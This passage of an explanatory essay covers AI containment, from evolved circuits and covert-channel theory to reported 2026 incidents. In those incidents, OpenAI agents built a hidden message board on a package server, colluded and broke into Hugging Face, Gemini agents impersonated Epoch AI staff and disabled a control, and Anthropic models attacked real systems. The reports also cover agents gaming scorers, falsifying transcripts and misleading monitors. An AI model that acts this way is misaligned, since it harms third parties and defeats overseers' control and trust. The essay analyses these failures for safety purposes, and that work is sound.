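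To find which cells mattered, Thompson first traced the wiring and set aside everything that had no path to the output, which was about half the circuit. A program then held cells at constant values, one after another, and left each one fixed unless the circuit's performance dropped. Some effects were too small for the program to detect, so Thompson also watched the oscilloscope for minutes at a time. Only 32 cells were necessary, but a few of these had no path to the output. One of them computed a value that no other cell received, yet holding that value constant badly disrupted the circuit. Thompson suggested that such cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic fields, but he did not establish which.

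The circuit also depended on its temperature and its place on the chip. It worked perfectly over the 10°C range in which it had evolved, but made occasional errors when Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C or cooled it to 23.5°C. When he loaded the same string into a different part of the chip, its performance fell by about 7%, though 100 more generations of evolution restored it.

### An oscillator that became a radio receiver

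*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an experiment in which Layzell tried to evolve a 25-kilohertz oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave. The equipment was ten transistors and a board of switches that could connect them in any combination. Engineers usually control an oscillator's timing with a capacitor, but Layzell provided none.

A random network of transistors almost never oscillates, so Layzell gave the algorithm some credit for a strong output, even if it was only noise. For frequencies above 60 hertz, the score was

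$$F = a + k\,\frac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\,\bigl(f^* - |f^* - f|\bigr),$$

where $a$ is the strength of the output, $f$ its average frequency, $f^*$ the target frequency and $k$ a constant. The ratio of the lowest to the highest measured frequency rewards steadiness. All the measurements for one score came from a period of two milliseconds.

Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target. Some circuits scored well without being stable oscillators. Their output on the oscilloscope was weak and fluctuated in frequency. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, which stayed steady enough for two milliseconds to earn a good score. The copper tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial. Many of the circuits that did not oscillate were so sensitive that their output voltage rose when someone held a hand near them.

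Some of Layzell's earlier circuits worked only while an oscilloscope was attached, because they used it as a path to ground. Some of the successful oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench, despite good power supplies and filters. Replacing the transistors with supposedly identical ones could change the frequency by as much as 30%. A simulation that included all the expected stray capacitance (unintended storage of charge) failed to oscillate. Bird and Layzell note that stray capacitance may also explain how Thompson's circuit kept time.

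### A complete list and an incomplete model

In both experiments, the researchers could have stated every action open to the algorithm. Thompson's algorithm could only write 1,800 bits, and Layzell's could only set switches. What they lacked was a complete account of what those actions would do. A digital designer predicts a circuit's output $y$ from its configuration $a$ and its input $x$. The real circuit also responds to $e$, which includes the temperature, charge left on components and radio waves in the room:

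$$y = g(a,x) \quad\text{in the design,}\qquad y = h(a,x,e)\quad\text{in the laboratory.}$$

Even if someone had time to check all $10^{542}$ configurations against $g$, the check would never reveal that a disconnected cell mattered.

The cooling plant's engineers also relied on an incomplete model, but this did them less harm. Their limits had margins of whole degrees, and a stray radio wave cannot noticeably warm thousands of gallons of water. In a circuit built from powerful amplifiers, a tiny effect can determine the output. A bound on effects can therefore hold despite gaps in the model if the omitted effects are small compared with the margin and nothing amplifies them.

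Neither experiment was an escape. Thompson removed the usual design rules on purpose because he wanted evolution to use the natural behaviour of silicon. According to Bird and Layzell, a device can develop a new sense like this only if it is physical, its parts have no fixed roles, and those parts respond to many kinds of stimulus. They knew of only one earlier example, which the cybernetician Gordon Pask built in 1958. He grew iron threads between electrodes by passing current through a metal-salt solution, and he increased the current whenever the device did what he wanted. After about half a day, it could tell a 50-hertz tone from a 100-hertz one.

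An ordinary computer does not meet the second condition, because its designers gave every transistor a fixed role. A program cannot turn a logic gate into an amplifier. But it affects how hard the machine works and how long each task takes, so it has physical effects beyond its intended output.

Bird and Layzell also argue that a simulated agent cannot develop a new sense in this way, because programmers must specify in advance how the simulated world can affect it. This favours simulation, though programmers may specify something they did not intend, as the designers of the yard did. The simulator also runs on a physical computer, so someone still has to consider the hardware, as Bob did when he pointed to the sealed oracle's transistors.

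### The confinement problem

Computer scientists were studying unintended paths out of a program long before anyone wanted to confine an AI. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who gives confidential data to someone else's program, such as an outside payroll service, and needs to be sure that it will not pass the data to the program's owner. Unlike a miscalculated wage, which shows up in the program's results, a leak usually leaves no evidence.

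A totally isolated program, one that keeps no memory between uses and never calls another program, cannot leak data. Lampson considered such isolation impractical because programs depend on the supervisor, the part of the operating system that manages files, memory and processor time. The customer therefore has to trust the supervisor, which must guard every path by which data might leave.

Lampson sorted these paths into three groups. Some use storage that the confined program can write and another program can read. Others use legitimate outputs, such as the bill for the service. He used the term "covert channels" only for the third group, paths that nobody intended to carry information, such as the program's effect on how busy the computer is.

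Later writers used the term "covert channel" more broadly and divided these channels into two types. *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, part of a US Defense Department standard known as the Orange Book, defines a storage channel as one in which one program writes something, directly or indirectly, that another can read. In a timing channel, one program affects how quickly the system responds to another by changing its own use of shared resources. Operators can close a storage channel by finding the shared storage and separating it. Timing channels are harder to close because programs that share only a processor can still slow each other down.

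Lampson thought the supervisor had to list every channel and block each one. But he doubted that any rigorous method could identify them all in even a moderately complex system. His own six examples were all he could think of, and he treated the list as complete for the sake of argument. Someone who lists the possible actions in a closed environment is in much the same position.

For the channels that remain, he suggested letting the customer specify in advance what the program feeds into them. The supervisor could then make the program's load on the computer match that specification, slowing the program down or creating unnecessary work if necessary. Because this could be inefficient, he proposed a less demanding alternative of accepting some leakage and limiting its rate.

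### Limiting a channel's capacity

A channel's capacity is the greatest rate at which it can carry information reliably, however cleverly the sender encodes it. This makes it a useful thing to bound, since nobody has to imagine the possible messages or codes. Suppose a channel carries $r$ binary signals a second and random noise flips each one with probability $p$. Its capacity is

$$C = r\bigl[1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)\bigr].$$

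With one signal every 1,000 seconds and a 25% chance of error, $C$ is about 0.00019 bits per second, or 16 bits a day. Adding noise lowers the capacity, but the capacity reaches zero only at $p=\tfrac12$, when the received signal is independent of the one sent.

The Orange Book adopted limits of this kind in the 1980s. It classed a covert channel's capacity as "high" if it exceeded 100 bits per second, roughly the speed of many computer terminals at the time. It accepted channels below one bit per second in most settings, and recommended that administrators be able to record the use of any channel faster than one bit every ten seconds. It tolerated slow channels because some were so deeply built into a system that removing them could make it much slower for its legitimate users.

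A later government manual, *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993), explains these drawbacks in more detail. It describes three responses to a known channel: eliminate it, limit its capacity, or record its use to deter people from exploiting it. Eliminating a channel often means giving each group of users its own share of a resource, which wastes whatever a group leaves idle. Some hardware, such as the connections between a processor and its memory, cannot be divided between users. Operators can restrict it to users with the same clearance at any one time, but other processors may then stand idle.

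Limits can reduce performance much less. In one system, designers made the time readings available to programs less precise, which reduced performance by 5% to 6%. Recording the use of a channel can fail to reveal leaks, because a program can encrypt what it leaks, and auditors may be unable to distinguish a leak from ordinary activity.

Proctor and Neumann (1992), in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, objected to the whole approach, arguing that a slow channel only postpones a leak. The answer to a yes-or-no question is a single bit, which a channel carrying a millionth of a bit per second will deliver in under twelve days. They accepted slow leaks where a secret soon expires, as with some battlefield information, or where it is worth less than the effort of obtaining it. For most installations, they wanted designers to eliminate covert channels entirely.

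They proposed processing each level of secrecy on its own computers and letting the levels share only specially designed disk drives and network equipment. The most extreme version uses separate machines with no electronic connection between levels. They considered this free of covert channels but often too inconvenient, since people would have to carry data between machines and coordinate the work by hand. Even then, the evolved radio is a reason to care about distance and shielding, because its circuits responded to computers that nobody had connected to them as a source of input.

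### What a verified kernel guarantees

Software can also keep programs on the same machine apart, and mathematicians can prove that it does so correctly. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel (a small operating-system core that controls access to memory and communication between programs). Its developers used a proof-checking program to prove that its code does what its specification requires. They also proved that, in a suitable configuration, the kernel prevents one program from altering or reading another's data without permission. These proofs are much better evidence than testing for the parts of the system they cover, because they apply to every possible sequence of requests.

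The proofs rest on the assumptions that the processor behaves as its specification describes, that certain start-up and low-level code is correct, and that devices that can write directly to memory are absent, trustworthy or controlled by other hardware. If any of these assumptions is false, the isolation could fail even though every step of the proof is valid. A specification of the logical operations of Thompson's chip, for example, would not have mentioned the link between disconnected cells.

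The proof of confidentiality covers storage channels but not timing channels. A modern processor keeps recently used data in small, fast memories called caches, and one program's activity can change how quickly another runs. Researchers on seL4 have therefore developed "time protection", in which the kernel divides such resources between programs or resets them before switching programs. Time protection requires a processor that lets the kernel divide or reset everything that can affect timing, and many common processors do not. Proving that it works also requires an accurate model of the hardware features involved, which manufacturers often leave undocumented.

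### A message and a terabyte

The value of a capacity limit depends on how much information would do harm. A day has 86,400 seconds, so a channel that carries one bit per second can carry 86,400 bits, or 10,800 bytes, in a day. That is several pages of plain text. A thief might instead want the model itself, in the form of its weights, the numbers a neural network learns in training. If they occupy a terabyte, the time needed is

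$$\frac{8\times10^{12}\text{ bits}}{1\text{ bit per second}} = 8\times10^{12}\text{ seconds} \approx 250{,}000\text{ years}.$$

The same calculation gives very different answers for smaller secrets:

| Capacity | 256-bit encryption key | 10,800-byte message | One terabyte of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bits per second | under 3 seconds | about 14 minutes | about 2,500 years |
| 1 bit per second | about 4 minutes | 1 day | about 250,000 years |
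| 1 bit every 10 seconds | about 43 minutes | 10 days | about 2.5 million years |

All of these channels would be too slow for stealing the weights, but even the slowest would deliver an encryption key within an hour. A speed limit that Proctor and Neumann would have considered worthless for protecting a password can therefore give an operator a great deal of protection against model theft. Even if the thief compressed the weights to a tenth of their size, sending them at one bit per second would still take 25,000 years.

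The limit has to cover everything that leaves, but the Orange Book limits each channel separately. Gligor recommends considering several channels together, although the standard did not require it. This matters when many instances of a model run at once. If a million instances each had a separate one-bit-per-second channel to the same recipient, they could send a terabyte in about 93 days. Operators also have to find a channel before they can measure it, so limiting the known channels does not limit the whole system.

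### Whether someone has to be listening

A side channel can do harm even without a sender and a receiver who both understand it. Lampson's case has both, because the program's owner can write the program and wait outside for the data. Proctor and Neumann explain that both ends often need malicious software, but they also describe signals simple enough for a person to interpret without any, and cases that involve no malicious program at all. A computer's workload may itself be secret, and anyone who notices the computer slow down learns something about that workload.

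The evolved radio picked up signals that nearby computers gave off as a by-product of their work. The algorithm that built the receiver contained no information about radio, but the signals raised the circuits' scores, so selection preserved whatever picked them up. Unless someone outside responded in a way it could detect, an agent trying to send a message out of a sealed environment could not tell a successful attempt from a failed one. Yudkowsky's chess player, who turns a circuit into a radio to reach the internet, therefore needs a network that will accept his signals and reply, which Layzell's circuits never had.

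The experiment is stronger evidence that information can get in. Circuits that respond to a person's hand could indicate whether anyone is in the room, although their designer gave them no sensor for it. Operators sometimes want to withhold such facts, for example so that a system can't behave well only when people are watching.

Yudkowsky concedes, with his example of the pebble and the Moon, that a physical effect can be real and still be useless to an agent. Engineers therefore need to remove only the physical interactions between the machine and the outside world that could carry a signal through the noise to something that would respond. Distance and shielding make this easier, and an effect as weak as the pebble's is almost certainly unusable. Effects inside a machine are harder to rule out with confidence, because people may misjudge what is usable, as they did when they thought Thompson's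 task was impossible.

The need for a shared code is also a weaker safeguard when both parties are copies of the same model, because their shared training may lead them to interpret a signal the same way without having agreed on its meaning. They don't need faint physical effects to communicate if an ordinary service connects them, as a package server did for OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents.

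## Isolated OpenAI agents that found each other through a package server

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had intended each agent to work alone. But the agents found they could leave messages for one another on a server that supplied them with software, and hundreds of them then joined in the break-in. The incident is an unusually well-documented test of whether operators can keep agents from communicating with one another, because OpenAI published a long technical report and let outside researchers read the agents' messages and reasoning.

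### One container per run, one server for everyone

OpenAI's research environment gave each run its own container, a walled-off part of a computer with its own files and programs. An agent inside could run commands, write code and install packages, which are ready-made software that other programs rely on. Separate controls determined what the container could reach over the network. Some tasks ran with no internet access, and others allowed limited browsing through a system OpenAI controlled centrally.

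Programmers usually download packages from public sites. To keep the containers away from those sites, OpenAI supplied copies of the packages from an internal server running JFrog's Artifactory. The server could make outside connections that the containers could not. Many runs logged in to the server with the same credentials.

OpenAI says these controls addressed risks including unauthorised outgoing connections, forbidden destinations and poor visibility of what agents did online, but it does not mention agents contacting one another. The design kept the agents off the internet by giving them a shared service, through which they gained access to each other. In Orange Book terms, the server was a storage channel.

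### From a note to a message board

On 8 May 2026 OpenAI gave an agent in training a spreadsheet task that referred to files on Google Drive. The agent could not reach the files, which unintentionally made the task impossible. It tried to reach the internet through the package server and failed, but the attempt accidentally left a file there.

Four days later, another agent needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent in a different environment might have the file, and left a note on the server asking any such agent to upload it. By 13 May other agents were finding notes like this and adding their own, forming a growing message board on the server. The agents' shared credentials already let them write files that others could read, so they did not have to exploit a security flaw to build the board.

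By 26 May the agents had reached the internet through a flaw in the server, partly by using information from the board. An OpenAI team noticed the board and some of the forbidden internet access at about the same time. A month later, agents used another flaw to take administrator control of the server. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the board again, but the on-call responders advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 4 July the agents made so many requests that the server went down.

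OpenAI took the server offline on 5 July. Over two days it removed the shared credentials from new runs, blocked the vulnerable parts of the server and restricted the requests agents could make. It resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the board or understand how much the communication mattered.

On 8 July agents found a new way to pass messages through a package server. The repairs had blocked the routes the responders knew about, but the agents still shared a service that recorded each agent's actions. Many of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Part of that training took place while the first board was available, so these agents may already have learned to look for help on a package server.

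The agents reached the internet again through flaws in the server. They found Hugging Face login credentials that users had accidentally made public, and combined them with weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for the company's platform, read some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its agents on 20 July, after investigating an alert about a later attack on OpenAI's infrastructure.

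OpenAI had run these tests without some of the safeguards in its public products, to measure the most the models could do. The research model was also a prototype that the company never meant to release. The incident therefore doesn't show how often a commercial agent would behave like this, but it shows what a capable agent could do in an environment that its designers considered isolated.

### What the agents wanted

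Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the main board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so only a small minority used the board. Agents could write to it with the minimal permissions they needed to install packages.

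The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. Some tasks were impossible because the flaw didn't allow a break-in. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the overwhelming majority of agents on the board had impossible tasks, although some had solvable ones.

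Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper describing the test and concluded from it that the scorer would also check how they obtained the flags. They spent days looking for ways to fool that check. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include this check, so the agents could have submitted the flags.

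METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. OpenAI says the agents inferred that Hugging Face might host models, datasets and solutions relevant to their tasks, and broke in to help them solve those tasks. In both accounts, the agents wanted to pass the test. METR's more specific explanation fits the evidence better, because many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution.

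The difference affects what operators should change. If the agents had attacked mainly to get answers, storing the answers more securely would have removed much of the reason for the attack. On METR's reading, that would not have helped much, but removing the impossible tasks would have.

The investigation was only partly independent. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and the investigators relied heavily on AI to sort through the records. METR acknowledges that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. The records were also not fully reliable, because about 7% of the transcripts contained commands or results that agents had falsified. All the falsifications the investigators found were small tests, but they could not rule out having missed more serious ones.

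### What many copies can do that one agent cannot

Sharma (2026), in *From chatbots to hackers*, reports OpenAI's view that the incident showed how large numbers of agents could pool information, preserve discoveries and build on one another's work. A simple calculation shows how much pooling can matter. Suppose that getting out of an environment takes two separate discoveries, and that an agent has a probability $p$ of making each one during its run. If $n$ agents work in isolation, the probability that at least one of them makes both discoveries is

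$$1-(1-p^2)^n.$$

If they share everything they find, one agent can make the first discovery and another the second. The probability that the group gets out is then

$$\bigl[1-(1-p)^n\bigr]^2.$$

With 1,200 agents and $p = 1/1000$, the first probability is about 0.12% and the second about 49%. The calculation assumes that the agents search independently. Copies of the same model tend to look in the same places, so the real benefit of having more agents would be smaller.

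Under the same assumption, one agent that ran 1,200 times as long and forgot nothing would also have a 49% chance. Pooling mainly reduces the time needed. A test lasting a few days might be safe with a single agent because the agent would not have enough time, but that protection weakens when the operators run a thousand agents that can share their findings.

Some of what happened on the board did require more than one agent. An agent's run ends when it submits its answer, so it can't use what it learns from the result. Agents on the board set up signals that would automatically send the others information about the scorer after their own runs ended. Some also volunteered to disable the program they were supposed to attack, to see whether the server would replace it with an easier version. If the experiment failed, the volunteer would almost certainly fail its own task, but the others would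 learn from the attempt. Agents working as recruiters looked for volunteers with little of their budget left.

METR judges that even very long-lived agents of similar ability probably could not have reached some of the board's milestones alone. But it is cautious about how much the cooperation achieved. By 13 July the agents had still not found a general way to fool the scorer, and some of the coordination may have distracted them from better approaches.

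The board also preserved knowledge after an agent's run ended. About ten hours after the main board began, its founder gave its notes to a new agent with the same task, which went on to coordinate hundreds of others. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left on the server and used it to regain administrator control. Operators who stop an agent therefore also have to remove what it has stored, or later agents will start with options that did not exist when the operators last checked the environment.

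Dividing the work let the agents pursue several approaches at once. While it was active, the coordinator gave out about a tenth of the assignments on the board, and the agents that received them often delegated parts to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had worked on something that originated with the coordinator. To avoid interfering with one another's work, the agents developed rules for claiming a task or vetoing an action, but they still sometimes came into conflict.

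Copies may also find each other without agreeing on where to meet. Two people who lose each other in a shop may both go to the entrance, because each expects the other to think of it. The agent that left the note on 12 May similarly expected some other agent to look in the same place. Agents with the same training and tools and similar problems are especially likely to make the same guess. By July they also had more direct evidence of other agents, whose package downloads appeared in the server's records. The agents did not have to be identical, since instances of GPT-5.6 Sol used the board alongside the research model.

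### Why agents with different tasks helped one another

Unlike the agents in the hide-and-seek yard, whose opponents gave them new problems to solve, the agents at OpenAI cooperated, often with agents whose tasks were unrelated to their own. According to SC Media's *OpenAI reveals agents planned ‘collective attacks’ via secret ‘message board’* (2026), OpenAI's Eric Wallace said at the Black Hat security conference that the agents reasoned that helping the group could save everyone time.

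The group also affected what its members were willing to do. One agent recognised that attacking an outside system went beyond its task, but decided to continue because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in, though some may have done so only briefly. Platformer reports that METR's search found three to six agents that briefly considered alerting a person to cheating or other unwanted behaviour, but none did.

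Copies of a model are likely to share its weaknesses of judgement as well as its abilities, so even a group this large might not include any agents that would object and report the rest. If one copy is willing to go along with its peers, most of the others probably are too, and each one that joins makes it easier for the next to justify joining.

### Whether the communication itself was the problem

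OpenAI does not consider communication between agents inherently problematic, although it can create risk. The company had trained its research model to collaborate, which is useful when a task is too large for one agent. *An Accidental Blackboard* describes a harmless case with a similar structure. Several coding agents kept their plans in a shared code repository, where they could see the progress the others recorded. One agent was building a component that evaluated possible solutions, while another was building the search that depended on it. The shared plans recorded where the two parts had to fit together.

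Those agents were all working on the same project from a common specification, and contact helped them do what people had asked for. In a closed environment, contact is a problem even when the messages are harmless, because the designers have worked out what each agent can do assuming it is alone. If two agents can exchange information, the designers have to treat them as one larger system with the tools, permissions and running time of both. Similarly, in the cellular automata, only the organism and its environment together formed an isolated system.

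Giving each run its own package server, with no storage that another run can read, would remove this particular connection. However, operators would have to prepare many more servers, and any package they forgot to include would be unavailable. A missing resource can make a task impossible, as the missing spreadsheet files did in May, and the impossible tasks led most of the agents to look for help elsewhere. Operators who withhold something therefore need to check that the agents can complete their tasks without it. After the break-in, OpenAI removed Artifactory from the environment and at first blocked all outgoing connections.

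Blocking internal storage isn't enough if agents can use storage on the internet. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* documents about 18,000 posts on an old, little-used German-language wiki. Its investigators believe OpenAI had given the agents a timed research task and permission to read the web but not to write to it. The agents found a way to post to the wiki anyway and used it to share answers and advice about avoiding their restrictions.

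The sources disagree about whether these agents were the swarm that attacked Hugging Face. The investigators believe they were a different group. The Indian Express' *OpenAI agents target obscure sites, Anthropic reveals 4th hacking incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed it was the same swarm, and that agents linked to the company had used at least ten outside websites as message boards. In both accounts, agents that could use the web to get information also found a way to use it to contact each other.

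Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) expect that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The agents' return to the package server after two days of repairs supports this view. But OpenAI never tried to separate the agents' use of the server before the attack, so the incident doesn't show that separation is impossible.

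### A second message board, with a different model

In October 2026 Trajectory Labs, an AI safety company, tested how agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Argon would respond to an impossible task. The company asked them to find the official answers to problems that did not exist in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and repeatedly told them never to give up. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, had not agreed to take part.

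Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in which the agents probed its site and impersonated its staff, without accessing any private data. On 20 October about 40 agents began searching the site for administrator credentials and test records. Epoch AI noticed them and set up a channel for them to write to its employees. Within three hours the agents had sent 487 messages, and some of the agents claimed to be employees, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini*.

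Trajectory Labs then moved the test to a local copy of the site. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* reports that some agents realised they were using a copy and got back to the real site. They did so again after the company added more restrictions.

The agents also used a shared cache of software packages as a message board, as OpenAI's agents had, though this experiment was much smaller. One agent posted a technique for getting past the restrictions on a deliberately vulnerable copy of the site, and another used the technique to obtain credentials and complete the task.

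This experiment makes it less likely that OpenAI's training alone produced the behaviour, because the model came from another company and its built-in safeguards were switched on. But OpenAI's staff had publicly described their agents' message board in August, so the Gemini agents may have known about the idea. Trajectory Labs had deliberately created the pressure to keep trying, so the result is a poor guide to ordinary use. Epoch AI did not independently verify which model the agents used.

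In a final phase, the company ran agents on machines with no internet connection and gave them a fake control that appeared to block network access. The agents disabled it in all three runs that finished. Isolation hadn't changed what the agents tried to do, but disabling the control didn't give them network access because there was no network behind it.

Trajectory Labs admitted mistakes in its procedures, including not getting Epoch AI's permission beforehand. It now recommends strict isolation for such tests, even those unrelated to cybersecurity. It suspended all its safety tests on 2 November, according to Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?*.

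### Markets for agents only

Some planned uses of AI need many agents to deal with one another, for example to buy and sell on behalf of different people. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomasev, Franklin, Leibo and colleagues classify such markets partly by how permeable they are, meaning how closely they connect to the human economy. They expect current trends to lead to a vast and highly permeable agent economy. In a completely impermeable market, agents could trade with each other without affecting anyone's money or goods outside it.

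An impermeable market would be a closed environment that still contained other agents. If the boundary held, a crash or fraud inside could not harm people, whatever strategies the agents invented. It would therefore be a good place to test auction rules before using them for real purchases.

However, an agent that shops for someone has to spend real money and have real goods delivered. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* gives the example of OpenAI's Operator, which can use a web browser to compare and buy products. A market that allowed this could not be impermeable, so most commercial uses require deciding how much can cross the boundary and who checks it.

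The market's rules would also cover only the official trades. The official output of OpenAI's agents was the flag they submitted to the scorer, but they reached Hugging Face by a different route. Traders would run on computers that need software, storage and updates, and any service they shared could let them communicate outside the market. They might have more reason to do this than OpenAI's agents did, because sellers can make money by secretly agreeing on a price.

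*Infrastructure for AI Agents* proposes shared systems and protocols that would let agents communicate and form agreements, and let others trace the agents' actions to a responsible person. The proposal assumes that agents will meet and aims to make their dealings visible. A supervised channel might have been enough for the agent that only wanted a protein file, and separate identities might have helped OpenAI's responders trace the messages sooner. Agents that wanted to deceive the scorer would still have had a reason to avoid the channel.

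If operators do let a market affect the outside world, they could pass every payment through a simple program with fixed limits, like the one that checks a cooling plant's settings. The spending limit would have to apply to the whole market, because a cap of $100 per agent would let 1,200 cooperating agents spend $120,000, and the total would rise every time someone started another copy.

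## Test networks that were believed to be offline

The agents in Trajectory Labs' final tests had no network to reach. Earlier in 2026, several of Anthropic's models had a live internet connection even though their instructions said they had no internet access.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes capture-the-flag exercises, the same kind of break-in test that OpenAI's agents were taking. Irregular, one of Anthropic's evaluation partners, provided the environments. The prompt said that everything was a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left some of the machines online without either company knowing. Unlike OpenAI's agents, these models could reach the internet without exploiting any flaws.

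In September, Anthropic counted four incidents, across seven runs, in which a model gained unauthorised access to someone else's real systems. In each run, a single instance worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours. The models ran without the safeguards that block cyberattacks in Anthropic's public products, which is normal for such tests.

| Model | What went wrong in the exercise | What it did to real systems | How the run ended |
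|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally made its own target unreachable | Took control of a third party's machine and read one person's data | It used up its budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It could not find the flag, and a real company had nearly the same name as the fictional target | Downloaded a company's user data and, in one run, deleted an account | It lost access, in the run that Anthropic studied most closely |
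| Claude Mythos 5 | A document in the exercise mentioned a software package that did not exist | Published a malicious package under that name, which ran on 15 outside systems, and entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Broke into an unrelated company's system | It recognised a real company and stopped |

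In one exercise, the model's own container was online. In another, the machines the model was supposed to attack were online, and the model reached the internet through them. Someone who checked only the model's container in that second exercise would have found no internet connection. If a test asks an agent to take over other machines, those machines have to be cut off from the internet too.

As with OpenAI's agents, impossible tasks contributed. The Opus 4.6 model recognised that it could no longer reach its target and tried to end the task, but another configuration error had broken the command for doing so. It tried to give up seven more times during the run.

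### A search that missed one incident

Anthropic started looking for such cases after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. On 23 July it began reviewing 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and it stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents. Neither of the two affected organisations it reached that month had noticed the intrusion.

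The search, much of it done by AI agents, missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while assembling records for METR. They included the Opus 4.6 incident, which had happened in January and gone unnoticed for about seven months.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including records from training and from many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed these and found the four known incidents again, but no others as severe.

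The result makes a large number of undiscovered break-ins unlikely, but four known cases are too few to test a detector well. A scan that caught only half of such incidents would still catch all four about one time in sixteen.

A model's reasoning can also mislead a reviewer that reads it. Anthropic tested one of its existing AI monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions because it believed Mythos 5's claims that everything was simulated and so concluded that the activity was permitted. It flagged about half when Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed it only the instructions, actions and results.

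METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents, with access to Anthropic's transcripts and employees for an initial period of eight weeks.

### How the models treated evidence that the network was real

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The prompt had said there was no internet access, and the models seemed to believe that the systems they found were part of the exercise. By September, Anthropic thought it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. It attributed their behaviour partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and partly to recklessness.

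Mythos 5 is the most worrying case. Early in the run, it reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet it had reached was simulated. When outside security scanners installed the package, it mistook them for scripted actors in the exercise.

To find out whether the model could have recognised the signs, Anthropic showed each piece of output from the run separately to other instances of Mythos 5. Those instances judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly said so about only 1% of its actions.

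Anthropic also edited the transcript and let the model continue from there. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, adding stronger evidence that the network was real increased how often it acknowledged that the network might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead at about the same rate. A line stating outright that the host was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package there, although in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated place to publish instead.

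The internal research model tried harder to find out where it was. After losing its target, it ran tests and concluded that it was inside a complete replica of the internet. Much later it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped. In July Anthropic treated this as a hopeful sign, because the newest of the three models then under review was the only one to stop. But when researchers replayed the run from the point where the model recognised the name, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It might have stopped later in the other replays, but the original outcome may have been lucky.

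Opus 4.7 recognised that the company it was attacking was real, but assumed that the organisers had arranged for the company to take part. Further evidence that the company was real therefore made no difference, but evidence about permission did. In replays where Anthropic added a notice from the company forbidding access, the model interacted with the site about 23% of the time, down from 69%, and almost always just to read information. A direct instruction not to access the site stopped the model from doing so completely.

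The false statement in the prompt therefore probably made the open connection more dangerous, because a model that expects no internet can assume that anything resembling it is simulated. Anthropic suggests that training may add to this, because many training environments are simulations and a model may learn to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure. If so, training models in closed environments could make them less careful when an environment turns out to be open.

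Giving models a way to stop may help. Anthropic replayed the research model's run with instructions that let the model end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. The model ended the task every time, within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

### Recreating the incidents

Seven runs are too few to compare models, so Anthropic built simulated exercises in which the only solution was outside the permitted scope. It counted how often a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or breaking into a third party's system. Mythos 5 did this in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, both newer models. The five other models tested ranged from 12% to 39%, so Mythos 5 looks like an exception rather than part of a steady trend.

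Anthropic warns against treating these percentages as estimates of ordinary behaviour. An automated auditor ran the exercises and tried to provoke misconduct, which probably raised the rates. Nobody knows how often models meet impossible tasks or unclear permissions in real use. In every harmful run, the model also correctly said that at least some of what it saw was fake. Comparisons between models are more useful because all the models faced the same kind of auditor, though Anthropic is cautious even about the models' exact ranking.

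A training decision may help explain why Mythos 5 did so badly. Anthropic had trained one version on exercises that included deliberately impossible tasks, which rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It released another version, trained without these exercises, that employees found much more usable. Anthropic now considers removing the exercises a mistake.

### Tests with the internet deliberately on

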